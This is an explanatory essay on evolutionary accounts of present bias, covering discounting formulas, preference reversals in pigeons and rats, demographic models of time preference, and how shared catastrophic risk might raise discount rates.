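# Evolutionary explanations for present bias and conflicting motives

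## What has to be explained about impatience and inner conflict?

Present bias is the extra weight that people and many other animals give to immediate rewards, beyond their general tendency to discount rewards for delay. It is one pattern in intertemporal choice, which means any choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Someone with a present bias resolves to save next month's pay but spends it when it arrives, or promises to start an essay on Saturday but watches a film instead. Pigeons and rats behave in a way that looks similar when the rewards are grain and water.

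This is odd behaviour for natural selection to have produced. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and an animal that passes up a large meal for a small one, or keeps overturning its own plans, seems to be wasting opportunities. People also struggle with themselves. They want a drink but wish they didn't, and some will pay to put it out of reach. Biologists, economists and psychologists have offered many evolutionary explanations, but an explanation can fit one part of the behaviour well without explaining the rest, so we need to separate the parts first.

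### Three formulas for the cost of waiting

Take a reward of amount A that arrives after a delay D, and call its value at the moment of choice V. The discount rate is the proportional fall in V for each unit of delay. Under exponential discounting that rate is constant:

V = A × δ^D

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.99 per day, each day of waiting reduces the remaining value by one percent, whether that day is tomorrow or a day next year. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this model in a five-page article in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that he called its central assumption "completely arbitrary". Economists adopted the model almost immediately anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

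Hyperbolic discounting uses a different curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. The discount rate at delay D is k/(1 + kD), which shrinks as D grows. With k = 0.1 per day, the rate is 10 percent a day for an immediate reward, 2.5 percent a day for one 30 days off, and 1 percent a day for one 90 days off.

The third formula, quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, keeps the exponential curve and adds a single penalty for anything that is not immediate:

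V = A if D = 0, and V = β × δ^D × A if D is greater than 0

The formula reduces to exponential discounting when β is 1 and produces present bias when β is below 1, with a lower β meaning a stronger bias. Economists like it because it is easy to work with. The discount rate departs from a constant only between now and the next period.

Some of the evidence that discount rates fall with longer delays comes from surveys. In one by the economist Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues describe, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Other findings weaken this evidence. The psychologist Daniel Read found that people discount more in total when an experimenter divides a stretch of time into shorter intervals, which alone can make discount rates look higher for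 short delays. When he asked about three successive eight-month intervals, he got about the same rate for each. Frederick and colleagues also plotted average rates across many studies, and the decline disappeared when they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less.

### A reversal in numbers

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per day can have 10 units of something today or 15 units in ten days. The 15 units are worth 15/(1 + 1) = 7.5 today, so the individual prefers the 10 units. If the same individual faces this choice 30 days earlier, the smaller reward is 30 days away and worth 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5. The larger reward is 40 days away and worth 15/(1 + 4) = 3.0, so the individual now prefers the larger one.

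This is a preference reversal, where the larger, later reward looks better when both are far off, but the smaller, sooner one looks better once it is near. The table shows the same two rewards under the hyperbolic formula and under a beta-delta formula with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99.

| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 10 units | Hyperbolic: 15 units | Beta-delta: 10 units | Beta-delta: 15 units |
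|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 8.1 |

Both formulas produce a preference reversal, but at different times. Under the hyperbolic formula, the two rewards have equal value ten days in advance, and the smaller one is worth more from then on. Under beta-delta, the larger reward is worth more until the smaller one is immediately available.

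Exponential discounting never produces a reversal. The value of the 15 units divided by the value of the 10 units is 1.5 × δ^10 at every distance, because the discounting over the days before the smaller reward arrives cancels out. If δ is above roughly 0.96 per day, the larger reward is worth more at every distance, and if δ is below that, the smaller one is.

### The pigeons that switched

Real animals do reverse their preferences. The standard demonstration is a self-control task, which offers a one-off choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Green, Fisher and colleagues (1981), in *Preference reversal and self control*, gave pigeons two lit keys to peck. *Preference in Asynchronous Presentation of Stimuli* (Yuan, 2009) describes the procedure. Each trial had a 30-second period followed by a 10-second outcome period. A peck on the red key brought 2 seconds of access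 to food at the start of the outcome period and then 8 seconds of darkness. A peck on the green key brought 4 more seconds of waiting and then 6 seconds of food. The experimenters varied only how early in the trial the keys lit up.

Every bird strongly preferred the small reward when the choice came 2 seconds before the outcome period, but preferred the large one when it came 28 seconds before. The extra wait for the large reward was 4 seconds in both cases. Every trial lasted the same total time, so a bird could not reach the next trial sooner by taking the small reward, which rules out one obvious explanation for the impatient choice.

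Rats behave similarly. In *Preference reversals with food and water reinforcers in rats*, Green and Estle (2003) added up to 25 seconds before both rewards, and every rat switched to the larger one, except one animal in the water phase. But this reversal does not occur in every species or set-up. Yuan tested hens with delays of 2 and 28 seconds and found that they chose the larger reward more often at the longer delay, but their overall preference did not reverse.

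### Impatience, diminishing impatience and time inconsistency

People often run three different things together under the word "impatience".

Impatience proper, or time preference, is valuing a reward less because it comes later. All three formulas include it. An animal that discounts at a steady 10 percent a day is extremely impatient, but it never goes back on a plan. It will choose the 10 units over the 15 however far away both rewards are.

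Diminishing impatience means that the discount rate is lower for long delays than for short ones when both are judged at the same moment. The answers Thaler collected are evidence only of this, because they compare several delays from a single moment.

Time inconsistency means departing from one's own earlier plan without having learned anything relevant since. A bird that abandons a berry bush because a hawk has appeared is responding sensibly to new information, so its change of plan does not need to be explained as irrational.

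Diminishing impatience does not by itself imply time inconsistency. Suppose someone today prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. To infer that they will take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes, we must also assume that they apply the same discount curve each day, measured from that day. Frederick and colleagues point out that the classic experiments recorded only the initial preferences, and that researchers seem to have taken the later switch to the $100 for granted.

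If people don't discount delays the same way on every date, diminishing impatience and inconsistency can each occur without the other. A farmer who expects thieves this week and quiet afterwards discounts steeply over the next seven days and hardly at all beyond them, so her impatience diminishes. Yet if the thieves leave when she expected, she will stop discounting steeply and do what she planned. Frederick and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a person discounts at a constant rate today and at a different constant rate tomorrow. This person would show no diminishing impatience on any day an experimenter tested them, but would still be inconsistent.

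Each of the three needs its own explanation. A constant risk of dying before the reward arrives is a reason to be impatient, although measured discount rates are far higher than any plausible death rate. But a constant risk produces an exponential discount curve, which doesn't lead to reversals of preference. A theory could therefore predict the level of impatience correctly without explaining why people change their minds. Many of the evolutionary proposals have trouble explaining these reversals.

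Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, tested directly for time inconsistency by having online workers split a load of tedious tasks, counting the zeros in strings of digits, between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose on the Monday and again on the first Wednesday, with the work in front of them. Among workers who knew that their Wednesday choice would take effect, the estimate of β was 0.581, a large shift towards putting the work off. The estimate was 1.009, which is no bias, among those for whom each choice had only a one-in-ten chance of counting.

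Reddinger also cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies that used one particular method. It found no present bias for money and an average β between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort. Money may be a poor test, since few people spend small winnings the same day, whereas a pigeon eats its grain immediately. Still, the human bias seems real for some goods and under some conditions, and fairly small on average. A theory that predicts a large bias everywhere would not fit this evidence.

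### Wanting and resisting the same act

Motivational conflict is the second thing to explain, and discounting does not explain it. In a discounting model, an animal assigns each option a single value and chooses the option with the highest value. Such an animal could reverse its preference every afternoon without feeling any struggle, because at each moment it would want only one thing. But people who are trying to give up smoking describe wanting a cigarette and wanting to avoid it at the same time. This kind of conflict can arise even when no outcome is delayed, as when a hungry animal sees food beside a predator and is motivated both to approach and to stay away.

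The most useful evidence comes from commitment, where someone acts today to remove an option that would tempt them later. Frederick and colleagues mention Christmas clubs, which lock savings away until December. They also describe an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, in which executive students at MIT set their own deadlines for three short papers, with a penalty of 1 percent for each day late. The students could have made everything due at the end of the semester and written the papers whenever they liked, which was seemingly the better choice. Many chose earlier deadlines anyway, risking penalties and gaining only the constraint. Few of them spaced their deadlines evenly, and the rest performed worse in the course than students with evenly spaced deadlines.

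Pigeons commit themselves too. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered pigeons 2 seconds of grain at once or 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second delay, and the birds always took the immediate grain. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier stage, in which a bird could peck its way either to that same choice or to the larger, delayed reward alone. The birds kept the choice open and took the small reward when the rewards were close in time, but they chose the option with only the larger reward when both were far enough off.

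A pigeon need not foresee its own weakness to behave this way. If one route has always led to the small reward and the other to the large one, a hyperbolic discounter will choose the second from far away for the same reason as in the table above. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes behavior that is harder to explain so simply. The pigeons could commit themselves to the larger, later food, after which the smaller, sooner food was still available but taking it brought punishment. Occasionally they committed themselves, then pecked for the small reward anyway and were punished, which was the worst available outcome. This looks more like a conflict that the commitment had failed to settle, but it could also be an ordinary reversal of preference as the food drew near. Commitment by itself therefore does not prove that two motives are active at the same time.

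### Kinds of explanation

Impatience and inner conflict can be explained in two ways. An explanation by mechanism describes how a body and brain produce the behaviour. An explanation by function describes how the behaviour, or the machinery behind it, helped ancestors reproduce, so that selection kept it. John Rae, a Scottish economist, offered something close to both in 1834, a generation before Darwin published his theory. He wrote that the sight of a pleasure within reach "seems to rouse all the faculties", which is a proposal about mechanism. He also observed that people in dangerous trades and unhealthy climates save little, because they may not live to enjoy the savings. An evolutionary biologist can turn this reason for impatience into a claim about function by asking whether ancestors who responded to danger in this way left more offspring.

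The two sorts of explanation do not compete. If brain studies showed that two valuation systems conflict over every tempting choice, we would still need to explain why selection produced two. Proof that impatience is advantageous in a dangerous world would likewise leave unexplained what happens inside an impatient animal. The hyperbolic formula summarizes choices without providing either sort of explanation, so a good fit to the curve is no evidence about what produces it.

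Evolutionary answers come in four kinds:

1. Adaptation. The impatient or conflicted behaviour itself raised reproduction. If so, it should vary with the conditions that made it pay, for example with how often delayed food fails to turn up.
2. By-product of a useful rule. Selection favoured a simple rule that works well in the situations an animal usually meets, and the odd choices appear when an experimenter builds a situation of another sort. The same animal should then do well in tasks that resemble its natural life.
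3. Mismatch. The trait served reproduction in ancestral conditions and misfires in present ones. This requires evidence about the past as well as the present, and the evidence about the past is usually the weak part.
4. A limit on what selection could build. A more patient or more unified animal would have done better all along, but the available variation, or the cost of the necessary nervous tissue, never allowed it.

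The choice between these explanations is an old one in the animal literature. In *When foragers discount the future*, Kagel, Green and Caraco (1986) reviewed the pigeon results and proposed that discounting might be an adaptive response to uncertainty in an animal's surroundings, but they could not rule out that the pull of immediate food is a constraint that makes animals worse foragers. A single explanation also need not cover everything. Impatience could be an adaptation while the reversals that come with it are a by-product, and inner conflict could have a separate history.

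## Why would natural selection make anyone discount the future?

The simplest evolutionary explanation for impatience starts with births rather than food. Suppose an ancestor could have a daughter this year or ten years from now. Waiting puts her at an evolutionary disadvantage because she may die first, and because the descendants of those who didn't wait multiply in the meantime. We can use population mathematics to calculate exactly how large this disadvantage is, so the explanation gives us a number to check.

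### The price of a later birth

It is easiest to count only females, so that each birth has one parent. Let l(a) be the chance that a newborn survives to age a, m(a) the average number of daughters that a female has at age a, and λ the factor by which the population multiplies each year. Once the mix of ages has settled down, this year's births must equal the daughters of mothers of every age. The mothers of age a were newborns a years ago, when the number of births was this year's number divided by λ^a, and a share l(a) of them survived. Adding up the ages and dividing by this year's births gives:

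1 = l(1)m(1)/λ + l(2)m(2)/λ² + l(3)m(3)/λ³ + …

Demographers call this the Euler-Lotka equation, which determines λ for any schedule of births and survival. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino 2025) derives it for a creature with three adult ages and then applies it to choice. If a gene alters the schedule, its carriers multiply at the new schedule's λ. The type with the highest λ eventually makes up almost the whole population, and two schedules with the same λ do equally well.

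If a female gives up one daughter now to have extra daughters n years later, she needs (λ/S)^n of them to keep λ, the yearly growth factor, unchanged. Here S is her chance of surviving each year in between. With no population growth and 98 percent annual survival, she needs 1/0.98^10 births to make up for one postponed by ten years, which is about 22 percent more. If the population also grows by 2 percent a year, she needs about 49 percent more.

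As a yearly rate, the discount is r + μ, where r is the population growth rate (the natural logarithm of λ) and μ is the mortality rate (minus the natural logarithm of S). This is about 2 percent a year in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The growth term is less intuitive than the mortality term. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, explain that in a growing population, one offspring today can have λ offspring of her own by the next period, so it takes λ offspring then to match one now.

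People don't have to think about descendants to discount this way. They want food, shelter and status, and those wants survived because of their effects on reproduction. If food at each age raises fertility at that age, the discount rate for births also applies to the benefits of food. When population growth and mortality are constant, the discount rate is too, so this basic model produces exponential discounting and no preference reversals.

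The same sum, taken from a later age onwards, gives what the biologist Ronald Fisher called reproductive value:

v(x) = the sum, over all ages a from x onwards, of [l(a)/l(x)] × m(a)/λ^(a−x)

Reproductive value is the number of daughters a female of a given age can still expect, with each one discounted for population growth and for the chance that the mother won't live to have her. It falls after maturity as her remaining years and fertility decline. The more reproduction someone has left, the more strongly natural selection favors a benefit to their survival.

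### Did short lives make people impatient?

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that changing a death rate that is the same at every age leaves the discount rate, r + μ, unchanged, because population growth (r) shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction to mortality (μ). This counts against the popular argument that our ancestors had little reason to wait for anything because they died young, which the formula seems to support because mortality is one of its two terms.

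Suppose, for example, that each female of a species has one daughter at age one and two at age two, then stops breeding, and that her chance of surviving each year from birth is always S. The Euler-Lotka equation becomes 1 = (S/λ) + 2(S/λ)². Survival and growth appear only as the ratio S/λ, so the birth schedule alone determines that ratio, which is one half.

| Annual survival | Mortality rate μ | Growth rate r | Discount rate r + μ | Births at age two that replace one at age one |
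|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.916 | −0.223 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.182 | 0.693 | 2 |

In the first row, a mother is less likely to live to have the later births. But the population is also shrinking, which makes each later birth a larger share of it and exactly offsets her lower chance of survival.

The population in the first row shrinks by a fifth every year, so it would soon disappear. Over thousands of years, growth must have been close to zero, and Robson and Robalino use this to qualify the result. If growth stays at zero (λ = 1), a population with higher mortality must also have higher fertility, and its discount rate is then higher. In the example, keeping the population constant with survival of 0.4 requires about 39 percent more births at each age, and one early birth is then worth 2.5 later ones instead of 2.

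The popular claim that people discount the future because life was short depends on what keeps the population in check. If crowding raises mortality equally at all ages, a new danger shrinks the population until fewer people die from crowding and total mortality returns to its old level. The discount rate then returns to its old level too. If crowding instead reduces births, the survivors of the new danger have more children and the discount rate rises. Knowing that life was short doesn't tell us which of these happened. Robson and Robalino suggest checking whether countries where people are now impatient, such as Egypt, had high mortality and high fertility in the past, and whether Sweden, where people are patient, had low levels of both. They don't offer data that would answer this.

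Deaths at particular ages have a different effect because they change the tradeoff in some choices more than they change growth. Suppose survival in the example starts at 0.5 and a predator lowers it to 0.4, but only between ages one and two. Growth falls by about 7 percent a year, which offsets only part of the added danger, so one early birth is now worth 2.3 later ones. If the predator kills newborns instead, growth falls but mothers are as safe as before, so one early birth is worth only 1.7 later ones. Danger to infants should therefore make mothers more patient about when to breed.

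Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a different rule for when an organism should mature if fecundity rises with the age at maturity. It should keep growing as long as fecundity rises by a larger percentage each year than r + μ_J, where r is the population growth rate and μ_J is juvenile mortality. Adult mortality affects this rule only through r. If adults start dying faster and nothing else changes, r falls and the best age at maturity gets later, the opposite of the popular claim.

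Tannira and Bettencourt also write that harsher environments bring reproduction forward. This holds if population growth stays fixed, but they show in their appendix that a uniform fall in mortality raises growth by the same amount. The claim that short lives produced impatience is therefore incomplete without an account of who was dying and what limited the population. The comparison between birds and mammals has the same weakness. Robson and colleagues point out that birds suffer less predation than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, live longer and put more into raising their young, as one would expect if mortality drives discounting. But that pattern could also depend on the ages at which flight reduces mortality.

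### Two percent a year

Economists approached the question by asking what interest rate natural selection would support. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart proposed that at an evolutionary equilibrium people will trade present for future consumption at the rate that leaves their fitness unchanged. If people traded at any other rate, a mutation that corrected the rate could spread. In Hansson and Stuart's model, the interest rate settles at the population growth rate, which is close to zero on an evolutionary timescale.

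The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), objected that Hansson and Stuart had treated children as genetic copies of their parents. A mother and daughter share only half their genes. Rogers considered a mother who can use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, with the return arriving one generation later, when the daughter is as old as her mother is today. At the same age the two have the same reproductive value, so their remaining fertility cancels out of the comparison. What is left is relatedness. A gene in the mother has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter, so the investment has to double over the generation to be worth making. In a population that isn't growing, the yearly rate is:

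i = ln(2)/T

where T is the length of a generation. With T = 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, this gives 0.024, or a little over 2 percent a year. Rogers noted that this is close to long-run real interest rates.

He then allowed for uncertainty about who would receive the benefit, since by the time it arrives the investor may be dead and may have several children or grandchildren. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a future benefit to survival at 5.9 percent a year over the first five years, and at 5.0, 1.2 and 0.7 percent a year over the next three five-year periods. A benefit that arrives when she is 40 is therefore worth about 53 percent as much to her as the same benefit at 20.

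Rogers himself pointed out that this is diminishing impatience without inconsistency. Her discount rates depend on her age rather than the length of the delay, so at 30 she will discount the years from 30 to 40 at almost the same low rates she applied to them at 20.

Rogers's calculations also bear on the argument about short lives. He compared two populations with zero growth, one with a life expectancy at birth of 20 years and the other of 80, and got nearly the same discount curve. This does not contradict Robson and Robalino's result, because Rogers was valuing benefits to survival rather than extra births. The higher fertility that a short-lived population needs raises the value of being kept alive later, which nearly offsets the effect of higher mortality.

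Rogers predicted that young adults would be the most impatient, and he cited high crime rates among the young and college students' steep discounting of the future as evidence. This is weak support, since any theory in which young people are impulsive would predict the same.

The 2 percent figure has held up less well than the general approach. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argue that it does not follow from Rogers's premises. His calculation requires that the mother make the transfer and be indifferent to making it slightly larger or smaller. But a 20-year-old can save for her newborn for 20 years, and a 30-year-old can save for hers for 30. For both to be indifferent, the interest rate would have to be about 3.5 percent for the younger mother and 2.3 percent for the older one. Because the market has only one rate,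 most such transfers will be zero, and a transfer of zero doesn't determine the interest rate.

They built an example of this. Individuals live for up to three periods, have resources only at age two, and can pass some of them to newborn daughters or to older ones. In equilibrium, individuals give to the newborns, and the transfer Rogers had in mind is zero. The rate at which individuals trade present for future consumption depends partly on relatedness, but also on how much food improves survival at two different ages.

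Robson and Szentes also objected that Fisher's reproductive value treats all offspring as alike, although a daughter who received a large gift has better prospects than a sister who received nothing. In their example, a mother guided by Fisher's measure saves too little. They added that Rogers's derivation of the 2 percent leaves out the chance that the intended recipient dies before the return arrives. They still credited Rogers with the central idea that reproductive value can serve as a utility function, provided that it is defined broadly enough to distinguish between such daughters.

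Relatedness may not make people impatient at all. Robson and colleagues later modeled a species with sex and one without, and found that under plausible conditions sex makes the species more patient, the opposite of what Rogers had concluded. In their model, a parent divides food between her own survival and that of her newborns, and nobody can save. Sexual parents give the survival of each offspring half the weight that asexual parents do, so they keep more food for themselves. More adults then survive from year to year, and a lower adult death rate is a reason to be patient.

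The same model also predicts how patience should change with age. A young adult whose food supply is growing will be able to give more to her newborns next year than this year. An extra unit of food does more good for a newborn who is getting little, so she should prefer food now to food later more strongly than growth and mortality would suggest. An older adult whose production is falling should, for the opposite reason, be more patient than her high risk of death implies. This roughly matches the observation that young people seem too impatient for their death rates and old people too patient. But the prediction concerns trades in food, and part of the young adult's impatience comes from expecting to have more later.

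### Could foragers have practised patience?

All these models assume that our ancestors could trade between present and future consumption. But hunter-gatherers had no banks, and most of what they gathered or killed would rot. If nobody could save or borrow, it is hard to see how natural selection could have shaped the rate at which people were willing to do so.

Robson and Robalino answer that foragers transferred food between people of different ages instead of from one date to another. In data from the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi and the Hadza, children eat far more than they produce for many years, then produce far more than they eat as adults. Apart from drinking their mother's milk, chimpanzees come close to feeding themselves throughout life. A human child in effect takes out a very large loan and repays it as an adult by feeding other children.

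In their model, the band pools its food at each moment and divides it among the age groups. Older groups are smaller because some of their members have died and, if the population is growing, because they come from smaller generations. Mortality and population growth therefore determine how much each young person gains when each old person gives up a meal, and they also determine the discount rate. The outcome is the same as if each person had maximized a lifetime utility function while free to borrow and save. If food affects fertility in the same way at every age, the best plan is to divide all the food equally.

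Children consume more than they produce, so the arrangement only works if people live long enough to make up the difference as adults. When Robson and Robalino combine human production and consumption with chimpanzee mortality, the adults never make up the difference, and the population would collapse.

This establishes that foraging life contained large transfers across the lifespan, and what the best terms for them would be. It is less clear that individual preferences produced them. Robson and Robalino concede that it isn't obvious how selfish individuals could sustain such wide sharing. If custom determines who eats what, a person with an unsuitable discount rate may never face a choice that exposes that rate to selection. Robson and Robalino suggest that people could adjust their own consumption slightly at different ages, and that private belongings such as bows and arrows allowed small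 investments. This is plausible, but such small choices would expose discount rates to much less selection than the size of the transfers suggests.

### A gap between predicted and measured impatience

The basic theory predicts that people discount the future at a rate equal to the population growth rate plus the mortality rate, and both were low for our ancestors. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates from modern hunter-gatherers that put ancestral mortality at about 1 percent a year for ten-year-olds and 4 percent for sixty-year-olds. Average growth must have been almost zero, because at 1 percent a year a single couple would have more than 10^43 descendants after ten thousand years. The theory therefore predicts a discount rate of 1 to 4 percent a year, but studies of people today produce estimates as high as 12 to 20 percent.

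For other animals the mismatch is far larger. The pigeons that Green and colleagues tested chose 2 seconds of access to food over 6 seconds of access that came 4 seconds later. If a bird valued food in proportion to feeding time and discounted it only because it might die first, it would need a more than two-in-three chance of dying within those 4 seconds.

Part of the gap between measured and predicted discount rates in humans may come from the measurements. Robson and Robalino doubt that the high rates found in experiments describe behaviour outside the laboratory, and suggest that these rates may partly reflect people's difficulty in thinking about the choices. If so, the gap is smaller than it appears, though even a true rate of 6 or 8 percent would be well above the prediction.

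Tannira and Bettencourt start from a general rule that an individual should wait while a reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. The discount rate is how fast delay reduces the reward's value. If a reward grows by a fixed amount each year, its growth rate after t years is 1/t, so with a discount rate of 5 percent the best time to collect is year 20. Someone who follows the rule stops waiting in year 20, as she planned from the start, so she hasn't changed her mind.

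Since only the difference between the two rates matters, anything that slows the growth of the reward looks to an observer like steeper discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt propose that this accounts for much of the unexplained impatience, and they name three sources. One is opportunity cost, which is what the individual could have gained by doing something else while waiting. A forager who sits by a ripening tree isn't hunting, and the lost hunting offsets some of the gain from the fruit's growth.

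Volatility is another reason to discount the future. If a reward grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, and η measures how much the individual dislikes risk, its effective growth rate is g − ησ²/2. Suppose a herd grows by 10 percent a year on average with a volatility of 30 percent, and its owner has η = 2. Volatility then lowers the effective growth rate by 9 percentage points, to 1 percent. If the owner has a 2 percent chance of dying each year, that growth is too slow to justify waiting, and she should slaughter the herd now. An economist who overlooked the volatility would conclude that she discounts the future at more than 10 percent a year.

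The penalty grows as people approach subsistence, the minimum they need to get by. In the formula that Tannira and Bettencourt use, someone with twice the subsistence level is twice as averse to risk as a rich person with the same η. At that level, the owner's penalty rises to 18 percent. At 10 percent above subsistence, she is eleven times as averse to risk as the rich person. She would look extremely impatient in a standard test even if her underlying discount rate were the same as everyone else's.

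These effects are large enough to explain the gap, but it is unknown whether they do. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest them as an explanation but don't fit them to the 12 to 20 percent estimates. Because slower growth and steeper discounting lead to the same choices, the framework could fit almost any measured rate after the fact. They recommend experiments that vary the growth, volatility and perishability of a reward separately from the risk of losing it. Volatility also explains choices about herds and harvests better than it explains laboratory choices, where the experimenter fixes both sums in advance.

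A steady penalty for volatility or lost opportunities also raises the discount rate by the same amount at every delay, so it makes people more impatient without making them inconsistent. Tannira and Bettencourt use uncertainty about hazards to derive discount rates that fall with delay, but they say they did not derive beta-delta present bias. They also leave out risks that strike many people at once, which could have pushed ancestral discount rates above the rates implied by individual mortality.

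## Can disasters that strike everyone at once explain stronger impatience?

Falls, snakebites and ordinary infections are idiosyncratic risks. They kill people more or less independently of one another, so in a large population they kill about the same share of people every year. Droughts and epidemics are aggregate risks, which strike many people in the same year and don't average out even in a very large population. Robson and Samuelson argue that aggregate risk could explain why people discount the future faster than population growth and mortality would lead us to expect.

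### Why shared risk slows growth

Suppose each member of a population leaves either 1.5 or 0.6 successors each year, with equal probability, counting herself if she survives. If the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning independent for each member, about half do well and half do badly each year. The population then multiplies by about 1.05 every year, the arithmetic mean of 1.5 and 0.6. If the risk is shared, the whole population multiplies by 1.5 in good years and by 0.6 in bad ones. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by 0.9, or about 0.95 per year. This yearly factor is the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.6, which is below the arithmetic mean whenever the yearly factors differ.

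After 20 years, half of them good, a population of 1,000 will have about 350 members if the risk is shared and about 2,650 if it is idiosyncratic. In general, if the yearly factor is g₁ with probability p and g₂ otherwise, then

long-run growth rate under shared risk = p ln g₁ + (1 − p) ln g₂

which is less than ln[p g₁ + (1 − p) g₂], the growth rate under idiosyncratic risk.

Collins (2013), in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, describes an extreme case in which each child has a single parent and, in each generation, either everyone has two children or everyone has none. The expected size of the population never changes, yet the population is almost certain to die out. After ten generations, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still existing, at 1,024 times its original size, and the expected size stays constant only because of this small chance.

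Shared risk slows growth in this way if good and bad years come at random. Robson and Samuelson give a counterexample in which good and bad years alternate. Females breed only at age two and have eight daughters in a good year but none in a bad one. Daughters born in one good year reach breeding age in the next good year, so their line multiplies by eight every two years. It would multiply by only four if every mother had four daughters regardless of the year.

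### Slower growth with the same trade-off

In the earlier example of a species, females have one daughter at age one and two at age two. With a constant 50 percent chance of surviving each year, the population is stable and one birth at age one is worth two at age two. If instead 80 percent of every age group survive in half of the years and 20 percent in the other half, average survival is still 50 percent. But the population multiplies by 1.6 in good years and by 0.4 in bad ones, so in the long run it shrinks by 20 percent a year.

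One early birth is still worth two later ones. A daughter born now must survive the coming year, and a mother who waits must survive it herself. A disaster that hits all ages alike lowers both chances of survival in the same proportion, so it gives the mother no reason to hurry or to wait.

The discount rate therefore stays at 0.693 a year, as does mortality calculated from average survival. But growth has fallen from zero to −0.223, so growth plus mortality is only 0.470. Robson and Samuelson prove that shared shocks reduce growth without changing the discount rate if they hit all ages equally and are independent from year to year. The discount rate then exceeds the sum of growth and mortality.

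Robson and Robalino explain this by imagining that the population first grows as if nobody died, and then loses the same share of every age group. Since the losses don't change the mix of ages, the discount rate equals the growth rate the population would have with no deaths, which depends only on births.

Collins writes that people facing shared risk should discount the future more than people facing idiosyncratic risk. This is true if the two populations must grow at the same long-run rate, because the one that suffers disasters then needs more births to make up its losses. As the example shows, it isn't true of two populations with the same births and average survival.

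Our ancestors may have been in this position. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan noted that hunter-gatherer groups today often grow by more than 2 percent a year, although growth over most of human history must have been close to zero. One explanation they suggested is that populations grow for long periods and then suddenly crash. Researchers who observe a group for a few decades would therefore usually see it growing. Robson and Samuelson's model implies that natural selection would fit the discount rate to the growth between crashes, even if the crashes cancelled all of that growth, as long as the crashes left the mix of ages unchanged.

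### How much could crashes add?

The discount rate exceeds the sum of growth and average mortality by ln(average survival) minus the average of ln(survival). The table applies this formula to five illustrative cases. In each case, survival is 98 percent in ordinary years, long-run growth is zero, and crashes come at random and hit all ages equally.

| Average years between crashes | Survival in a crash year | Average mortality (% a year) | Discount rate (% a year) | Excess (percentage points) |
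|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 40% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 4.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 5% | 3.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

A crash that kills 60 percent of people every fifty years adds only 0.6 points. Adding 4 points would take a crash that kills 95 percent of people about once every two generations.

A population would also need extraordinary fertility to recover from such crashes. With no deaths, it would have to grow by 8 percent a year. Robson and Robalino use birth rates from the Ache of Paraguay, about 0.15 daughters a year for each woman between 15 and 45, and calculate that a population with these births and no deaths would grow by 5.5 percent a year. To grow by 8 percent, each woman would need to have about 0.28 daughters a year over the same ages, or roughly 17 children in total.

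Even 5.5 percent may be too high, because the calculation assumes that newborns are as likely to survive as adults. If a third of newborns died in infancy in good and bad years alike, the calculation would give a discount rate of only about 4 percent.

Robson and Robalino chose their examples, in which a crash comes every 20 or 100 years, to bring long-run growth down from 5.5 percent to about zero. They suggest that events with a 1 percent chance of happening each year could easily have gone unnoticed in the geological record. As evidence that very severe crashes are possible, they cite a genetic study by Wangjie Hu and colleagues, who inferred that our ancestors' population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But the theory needs crashes to be frequent as well as severe, and a single loss of 99 percent, spread over a million years, reduces average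 growth by only about 0.0005 percent a year.

The 200-year case is close to the assumptions in *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of how people spread through the landmass that once joined Australia and New Guinea. It uses an estimate for vertebrates of a 14 percent chance per generation of a catastrophe that kills half the population on average. For a human generation of about 29 years, that means about one catastrophe every 200 years, which adds only 0.1 points to the discount rate. The simulated catastrophes also strike clusters of neighbouring areas instead of the whole landmass. If some regions prosper while others suffer, and people move between them, part of the risk averages out again.

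Other research supports the idea that populations fluctuated, but doesn't show that they crashed often enough. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* reviews simulations in which foragers commonly go through cycles of depleting their food, declining and recovering. However, a slow decline caused by hunger could reduce births as well as survival, and it might not affect all ages equally. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* describes evidence of boom and bust among prehistoric foragers, but starts from the principle that the scarcest resource limits a population's size at any one time. If such a limit held a population steady, its lack of growth could be explained without crashes.

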